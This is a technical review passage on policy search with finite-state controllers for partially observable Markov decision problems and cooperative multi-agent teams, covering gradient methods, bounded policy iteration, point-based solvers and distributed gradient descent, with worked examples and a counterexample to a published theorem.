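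The search's only upper bound on the value of the best policy of any size is the value of the fully observable problem, and this bound is loose whenever hidden information matters.

### Calculating the gradient or sampling it

With a known model, a designer can either compute the gradient exactly or estimate it from simulated trials, as the learning algorithm does. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues compared the two methods on a five-location version of the load/unload problem, using a two-node controller. They tuned the learning rate for each method, averaged the sampled results over 30 runs, and measured progress against computing time.

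At a discount factor of 0.9, the exact gradient clearly outperformed sampling. At 0.995, the methods were about equal. The paper states that sampling does better at higher discount factors, but it lists no values above 0.995.

Both methods slowed down as the discount factor approached 1, but the exact method slowed down more because it solved its equations by successive approximation, which needs more iterations when distant rewards count for more. The sampled trials ended at random, after an average of 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 steps at 0.995. A perfect round takes eight steps on this track, so at 0.9 most trials of an untrained controller end before it earns anything. Longer trials take more time but also provide more information.

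The crossover depends partly on how the program solved the equations. With five locations, there are 8 states and 16 node-state pairs, and ordinary elimination solves the 16 linear equations equally quickly at any discount factor. The number of states is a stronger reason to use sampling. An exact method must process every state at each iteration, which is impossible when states combine many features, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues reported that they could easily build problems with many states and few observations on which sampling was far faster, but they gave no figures.

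### Growing a controller by dynamic programming

Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* (1997) uses controllers and value functions to improve each other. The algorithm evaluates a controller by solving linear equations, which gives one vector of state values for each node. It then performs a dynamic-programming update on these vectors. If a new vector is at least as good as an old node's vector in every state, the algorithm changes that node's action and arrows to match. If a new vector is better only at some beliefs, the algorithm adds a node. It removes nodes that are no longer needed.

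Each update in Hansen's algorithm makes a non-optimal controller better for at least one belief and worse for none, and after finitely many updates the controller is within any chosen distance of the optimum. On ten test problems, the algorithm was between 10 and over 120 times faster than value iteration, which repeats the dynamic-programming update without evaluating a controller in between. But it uses the same update, which Hansen considered infeasible beyond about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations. Some of the controllers it produced had several hundred nodes.

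Lusena and colleagues ran the side-by-side test that the maze experiment lacked, though with their own search methods. They fixed the amount of memory and looked for good policies using local search, simulated annealing (which accepts some random changes early on) and a genetic algorithm. They also ran Hansen's algorithm on the same ten problems. When it finished within two hours, it was about as fast as their methods and sometimes faster. On the larger problems it took longer than that or failed numerically, and they stopped one run after about 40 hours.

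The comparison was slightly uneven. Hansen's algorithm solved for an infinite horizon with discounting, while the searches maximised total reward over a fixed number of steps. Lusena and colleagues also used weaker linear-programming software than Hansen had. Still, the results support the argument for limiting memory in advance.

They also found that the searches were more likely to reach an optimal policy when given more memory than the policy needed. Aberdeen and Baxter later found something similar on the Heaven/Hell problem. This weakens one attraction of the 1999 approach, because the smallest sufficient controller may not be the easiest to find, and branch and bound becomes much slower with every added node.

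### Plans that pay off only when complete

Gradient ascent can get stuck when several actions are useful only together. Poupart and Boutilier (2003), in *Bounded Finite State Controllers*, gave the example of a system that asks users questions to learn their preferences. Each question carries a penalty, and a sequence of answers is valuable although no single answer is worth much. If the initial policy asks nothing, slightly raising the probability of one question only adds to the penalty, so gradient ascent leaves the policy unchanged.

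Braziunas and Boutilier made the same criticism in *Stochastic Local Search for POMDP Controllers* (2004). They proposed a randomised local search whose heuristics imitate the sequential reasoning used in dynamic programming. It consistently found better controllers than gradient ascent did.

Poupart and Boutilier's own remedy, bounded policy iteration, adapts Hansen's algorithm to a controller of fixed size. It takes one node at a time and looks for a random mixture of the nodes that a dynamic-programming update would create. The mixture must be better than the old node in every state, by at least the same margin. A linear program finds the best mixture without generating all the new nodes. For a controller with 4 nodes, 4 actions and 9 observations, like those in the maze experiment, this program needs 149 variables, while one that listed every new node would need more than a million.

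Bounded policy iteration can also get stuck at a local optimum. This happens when every node's value function touches the updated value function at some belief, so that no node can improve at all beliefs at once. Poupart and Boutilier showed that gradient ascent's local optima also meet this condition, at least for the nodes that the agent can reach, so bounded policy iteration can get stuck in more places than gradient ascent. To escape, the algorithm looks one step ahead from each belief where the functions touch, finds a belief whose value it can improve, and adds a node for it. With this addition, it consistently found the optimal policy on a preference problem and a modified version of Heaven/Hell, while gradient ascent reached only a local optimum on both.

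According to *Analyzing and Escaping Local Optima in POMDP Planning as Inference*, local methods such as gradient ascent, bounded policy iteration and stochastic local search generally cannot guarantee finding the best controller because the optimisation problem is non-convex.

### Value functions at selected beliefs

Value-based methods had meanwhile become much more scalable. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), published in 2003, updates the value function only at a selected set of beliefs, which it finds by simulating runs of the problem. It keeps at most one vector for each selected belief, so the list cannot grow uncontrollably as it does in exact dynamic programming. However, the result is only approximate at other beliefs.

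Poupart and Boutilier compared bounded policy iteration (BPI) with PBVI on four benchmark problems:

| Problem | BPI: nodes | BPI: seconds | BPI: reward | PBVI: vectors | PBVI: seconds | PBVI: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-avoid | 940 | 59,772 | −9.18 | 1,334 | 180,880 | −9.18 |
| Tiger-grid | 1,500 | 163,420 | 1.81 | 470 | 3,448 | 2.25 |
| Hallway | 1,500 | 249,730 | 0.51 | 86 | 288 | 0.53 |
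| Hallway2 | 1,500 | 274,280 | 0.28 | 95 | 360 | 0.34 |

Tag-avoid has 870 states, close to the size of the largest maze from 1999, and PBVI, a value-based method, could now handle a problem that large. The controller method reached the same reward on Tag-avoid in a third of the time. On the other three problems, PBVI earned more reward and was between 47 and 867 times faster.

Part of the difference arises because PBVI tailored its policy to one starting belief, while bounded policy iteration was designed to improve the controller for every belief. If the agent can reach only a few beliefs from its starting point, much of bounded policy iteration's computation is wasted. The 1999 controller searches avoid this problem because, like PBVI, they optimise for a given start.

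Later point-based solvers such as HSVI and SARSOP maintain both a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. Unlike the 1999 methods, they can therefore bound how far their policy is from optimal.

### Controllers for verified systems

Fixed controllers remain useful in formal verification, where a designer must prove that a system meets a requirement, such as reaching its goal with a probability of at least 0.9. With the controller fixed, the system is an ordinary Markov chain, so standard model-checking software can test the requirement without tracking beliefs.

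In *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021), Heck, Spel and colleagues started from a controller with a fixed memory structure and searched for action probabilities that would satisfy such a requirement. They calculated the gradient in essentially the same way as the 1999 paper, solving one system of linear equations for the values and another for each adjustable probability. They started each probability slightly above 0.5 to avoid possible flat points at exactly 0.5. If the search reached a local optimum that failed the requirement, it restarted from a random point.

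The most successful version used only the sign of each derivative and momentum from earlier steps. It always outperformed particle swarm optimisation, a method that samples many candidate settings, and was often at least ten times faster than a method based on convex optimisation. The convex method did better on one family of problems, in which a robot samples rocks. Gradient search solved a maze with 2,624 adjustable probabilities, but every run on a version with 61,000 states and 29,749 probabilities exceeded the two-hour limit.

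## Teams of agents that learn from a shared reward

The methods described so far control a single agent that receives all the available observations. In 2000, Peshkin and colleagues applied policy search to teams in which each agent sees only its own part of the world.

The model used by Peshkin and colleagues has one set of states and several agents. At each step, each agent receives its own observation, which depends on the state, and chooses an action. The next state and the reward depend on all the actions together, and every agent receives the same reward. Peshkin and colleagues called this a partially observable identical payoff stochastic game. It is now usually called a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a name from a paper at the same conference, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000, online 2013).

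If every agent saw the full state, the team could act like one agent with a larger set of actions. The best policy would need no memory, and each agent could carry out its own part. When the agents have separate observations, each agent's best action depends on what its teammates will do, which depends on what they have seen. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that an agent in a team generally has no single estimate, like the belief state, that summarises its history. Value functions over beliefs therefore cannot be applied directly to teams.

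Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Their proof encodes a tiling puzzle. Each agent is told one position on a huge grid and names a tile for it, without knowing its teammate's position. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

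The number of policies grows extremely fast even in tiny problems, following a formula given by Amato (2024) in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With two actions, two observations and four steps, an agent has 15 possible histories and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, so two agents have about a billion joint policies. A fifth step raises the number of joint policies to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Peshkin and colleagues avoided this growth by giving each agent a memoryless policy or a small finite-state controller.

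### What independent agents cannot do

Separate controllers cannot coordinate their random choices. In an example from Peshkin and colleagues, one controller chooses a drink and another chooses food. The ideal diet is vodka with pickles at 10% of meals and milk with cereal at the other 90%. A central controller can choose both items with one random draw. Independent controllers can serve each item in the right proportion, but then vodka comes with cereal at 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of meals and milk comes with pickles at another 9%, so 18% of meals are mismatched. Vodka comes with pickles at only 1% of meals.

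Agents can coordinate using memory instead of shared randomness. If both agents use ten-node controllers to count meals and start together, they can serve vodka with pickles at every tenth meal. More generally, Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy if agents can use their full histories. The lack of shared randomness therefore matters when memory is limited, as it is in Peshkin and colleagues' method.

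### Why each agent can learn alone

A central program could train all the controllers together by following the gradient of the team's expected reward. In distributed gradient descent, each agent instead applies the single-agent learning rule to its own controller, without knowing what the others observe or do. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the two methods make exactly the same updates.

Let hᵢ be agent i's own record of the trial so far, and μᵢ its policy. The agents choose independently given their records, so the probability of their joint action is a product:

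Pr(a₁, …, aₘ) = μ₁(a₁ | h₁) · μ₂(a₂ | h₂) · … · μₘ(aₘ | hₘ)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If w is a weight of agent k, only agent k's term contains it, so all the other derivatives are zero:

∂ ln Pr(a₁, …, aₘ)/∂w = ∂ ln μₖ(aₖ | hₖ)/∂w

Apart from this derivative, the learning rule uses only the team's rewards, the discount factor and the learning rate. Agent k has access to all of these, so it can calculate its own part of the joint update. Transitions between memory nodes add factors to the product, and these factors separate in the same way. The two methods also generate the same distribution of trials, because it makes no difference whether one program or several agents draw the actions.

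The result has three conditions:

- The agents must share a reward. Otherwise each agent climbs a different function, and their combined step may not be the gradient of anything.
- They must learn simultaneously, from the same trials and at the same learning rate.
- Their parameters must be separate. If two agents share a weight, its derivative contains a term from each of them, and neither can calculate the total from its own record.

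The gradient formula in the conference proceedings ends the trace one step early and omits the choice of nodes. Taken literally, it gives an action no credit for the reward that immediately follows it. A corrected text fixes both errors.

### A safe payoff and a risky one

Following the team's gradient does not guarantee a good result. Peshkin and colleagues tested the method on a two-step game by Craig Boutilier, in which both agents see the full state. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, where the team's reward is 5 whatever happens next, and a risky branch, where each agent picks action a or b. The reward on the risky branch is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they do not.

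Let p be the probability that Agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let x and y be the probabilities that Agents 1 and 2 then choose a. Ignoring the discount, which is the same on both branches, the expected reward is

V = 10p(2x − 1)(2y − 1) + 5(1 − p)

The best policies take the risky branch and always match, for a reward of 10. But if the agents start with x = y = 0.5, the risky branch has an average reward of zero. The slope with respect to p is then −5, and the slopes with respect to x and y are zero, so the gradient points towards the safe branch.

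At p = 0, the agents no longer learn anything about matching. If Agent 2's probability y is between 0.25 and 0.75, Agent 1's expected reward from the risky branch is at most 5, whatever it does there. Agent 2 cannot change the reward while p = 0. A learner that adjusts raw probabilities and stops at the limits of 0 and 1 can therefore stay at a reward of 5 forever.

In the experiment, the agents typically moved towards this outcome at first, but all ten runs ended close to 10. Peshkin and colleagues explained that softmax probabilities never reach zero, so Agent 1 still takes the risky branch occasionally and Agent 2 still benefits from committing to one action. Chance breaks the tie between a and b, because after a successful match both agents become more likely to repeat their actions.

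The agents learn to match more slowly as p falls. Near the tie, an exact softmax gradient makes p shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The sum of 1/t grows without bound, so the small updates to x and y eventually add up to a firm preference for one action. Once (2x − 1)(2y − 1) exceeds ½, the risky branch is worth more than 5 and p rises again.

### Local optima and Nash equilibria

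A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is strict if every such change lowers the reward. With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but some worse joint policies are too, such as the safe outcome above.

Theorem 3 states that some local optima of gradient search are not equilibria. Peshkin and colleagues described a value function with two peaks along one agent's parameter. Gradient search can stop at the lower peak, although the agent would gain by jumping to the higher one. Peshkin and colleagues did not construct a game with this value function, but Boularias and Chaib-draa's memory example also has a local optimum that is not an equilibrium. In it, a single agent controls both p and q and could double its reward by changing them together.

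The result depends on what the agents can see and remember. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) studied agents that observe the full state, adjust their action probabilities directly and have some chance of visiting every state. Under these conditions, gradient search stops only at equilibria, because each agent faces an ordinary fully observable problem when its teammates' policies are fixed, and such a problem has no inferior local optima. If an agent has partial observations and a small memory, its problem can have inferior local optima.

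In Theorem 2, Peshkin and colleagues claim that, conversely, every strict equilibrium is a local optimum. This is not true in general. They showed that the reward falls if either agent changes its parameters alone, then concluded that it falls in every direction without considering changes by both agents at once.

The following counterexample is not in their paper, but it is easy to check by hand. Let x and y be the two agents' parameters, and let

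V = −x² − y² + 3xy

Starting from the origin, changing x alone gives V = −x² and changing y alone gives V = −y², so the origin is a strict equilibrium. But if both agents move by the same amount, V rises to x², so the origin is a saddle point rather than a local optimum.

A simple partially observable game produces this function. Two memoryless agents each act twice and always see the same observation. They choose action a with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y. The team earns 1 for each agent whose two actions differ, and it gains another 1.5 if the agents' first actions match or loses 1.5 if they do not. Without discounting, the expected reward is 1 + 2(−x² − y² + 3xy). The agents are at a strict equilibrium when both choose by fair coin toss, with an expected reward of 1, but the team earns 1.5 if both always choose a.

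Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) showed the same kind of gap more generally in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*. They proved that gradient learners almost surely avoid some local equilibria, even in potential games. In a potential game, one function gives the change in each agent's reward when that agent alone changes its strategy. A shared reward is the simplest case.

Theorem 2 does hold for strict equilibria of one-shot games if they are pure, meaning that every agent plays one fixed action. If each agent shifts a small probability ε to other actions, the team's losses from the individual changes are proportional to ε, while any gain from changing together is at most proportional to ε², so the losses are larger when ε is small. *Gradient play in stochastic games* extends this result to fully observable games with many steps, where strict equilibria are always pure. Pure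 strategies lie on the boundary of the parameter space, and Peshkin and colleagues excluded that boundary from their proof for simplicity.

### Soccer with a limited view

The paper's larger experiment was a simulated soccer game on a 6 by 5 grid, with two learners against one opponent that followed a fixed strategy. Players could move in four directions, stay or pass. A player who tried to enter an occupied cell lost the ball to the player standing there. A goal ended the game and gave a reward of 1 or −1.

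In the partially observable version, each learner observed who had the ball and whether each of the four neighbouring cells was open, occupied or off the field, but not its own position. Peshkin and colleagues compared a central Q-learner, which chose both players' actions from a table of estimated values, with two memoryless agents trained by distributed gradient descent. They averaged results over 10 runs against each of three opponents: one that moved at random, one that chased the ball and one that defended its goal.

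The Q-learner appeared to find the best joint policy when it could see the full state, though it learned slowly against the random opponent. With the limited view, it reached a good policy in some runs and a bad one in others. The agents trained by policy search did considerably better with the limited view, although each saw only its own observation and the Q-learner saw both.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of policy search. The Q-learner's final policy was deterministic, while the other agents could act at random, which can help when different states look the same. The Q-learner also had to learn far more values, because its central table covered up to 19,683 pairs of observations and 36 joint actions, or about 709,000 entries, while each of the other agents had at most 3 × 3⁴ = 243 observations and six actions. Peshkin and colleagues attributed the result to the combination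 of policy search and a different class of policies.

Removing the pass action significantly worsened the learners' results against the chasing and defending opponents, but not against the random one. This is good evidence that they had learned to use passing, although they may have just passed whenever an opponent was in the way. Four-node controllers did not improve results appreciably, so the experiment gives little support for adding memory in this game.

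Two agents with four-node controllers also did considerably better than the limited-view Q-learner against a team of one chaser and one defender. In informal tests against one defender and more than two chasers, the learners mostly rushed to their own goal and stayed there. This may have been a local optimum, but it may also have been sensible, because a game without goals earns zero, which is better than losing more often than winning.

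### Noise in larger teams

A shared reward measures how well the team did, but not how much each agent's action contributed. Suppose each of n agents independently adds 1 to the team's reward or subtracts 1, with equal probability. The variance of the reward is n, of which each agent contributes 1. The number of trials an agent needs to estimate its own gradient to a given accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to n. Peshkin and colleagues asked whether the gradient would stay strong enough in more complex problems.

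Later methods reduce the noise with a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that replaces the raw total in the update. A centralized critic uses every agent's observations and actions during training, and the agents do without it afterwards. According to Amato, two methods called COMA and MADDPG made this approach popular. COMA compares the team's estimated reward with the average over the agent's own alternative actions, keeping its teammates' actions fixed:

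Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(h, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, and a₋ᵢ stands for its teammates' actions. In the example with n choices, the subtraction removes the teammates' contributions exactly and leaves the agent with its own +1 or −1.

Giving each agent its own accurate critic produces the same answer in this example, because each critic averages over what the teammates might do. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, once the critics have converged, updates with a centralized critic have at least as much variance as updates with separate critics. Noise from the shared reward is therefore a reason to use a critic, but not necessarily a centralized one. The main advantage of a centralized critic is that it needs less relearning when teammates change their policies.

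Some centralized critics take the hidden state as input but not the agents' histories. Amato warns that these critics can be arbitrarily wrong. In a team version of the tiger problem, such a critic has only two values, one for each position of the tiger. Listening doesn't change either value, so the critic gives the agents no reason to listen.

### Training together or separately

Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues with extending REINFORCE to cooperative teams. Their algorithm is not widely used now, but Amato uses Theorem 1 to explain why independent and centralized training are more similar than they appear. The leading example of each is a version of proximal policy optimisation. IPPO's critics use local information, while MAPPO's critic is centralized, and the two typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. However, the usual versions of IPPO train one network for all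 agents, so they don't meet the theorem's condition that agents have separate parameters.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between shared and separate networks for value-based learners. A shared network needs less data but does not specialise in each agent's role. Separate networks specialise better, but they usually take longer to settle and need more resources as the number of agents grows. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports a consensus that access to joint information during training brings modest but reliable gains on purely cooperative benchmarks. Its own tests did not show a universal advantage when agents' interests partly conflicted.

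*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) compared independent and central Q-learning in a predator-prey game and found that the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions could change the result. It also recommends checking how much of the state space the agents have explored. Peshkin and colleagues reported neither the tie-breaking rule nor the extent of exploration for their soccer Q-learner, whose large Q-table may have been partly empty.

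Theory has advanced further for teams that see the full state. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that independent policy gradient reaches an equilibrium to within any tolerance ε in on the order of 1/ε² iterations with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with sampled ones. Their proof uses the same idea as Theorem 1, that the agents' separate updates amount to gradient ascent on one common function. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, reduced the bound for exact gradients to the order of 1/ε for a variant called natural policy gradient. These results guarantee an equilibrium but not necessarily a good one, so the safe payoff of 5 in Boutilier's game would satisfy them.

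Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, extended such guarantees to some partially observable games. Their agents do not communicate, and each uses a window of its recent observations and actions. The amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. But the proof requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, which rules out soccer, where players block each other and take the ball. It also requires old information to lose its value quickly. The load/unload problem fails this condition even with one cart, because the last station the cart visited matters until it reaches the other one.
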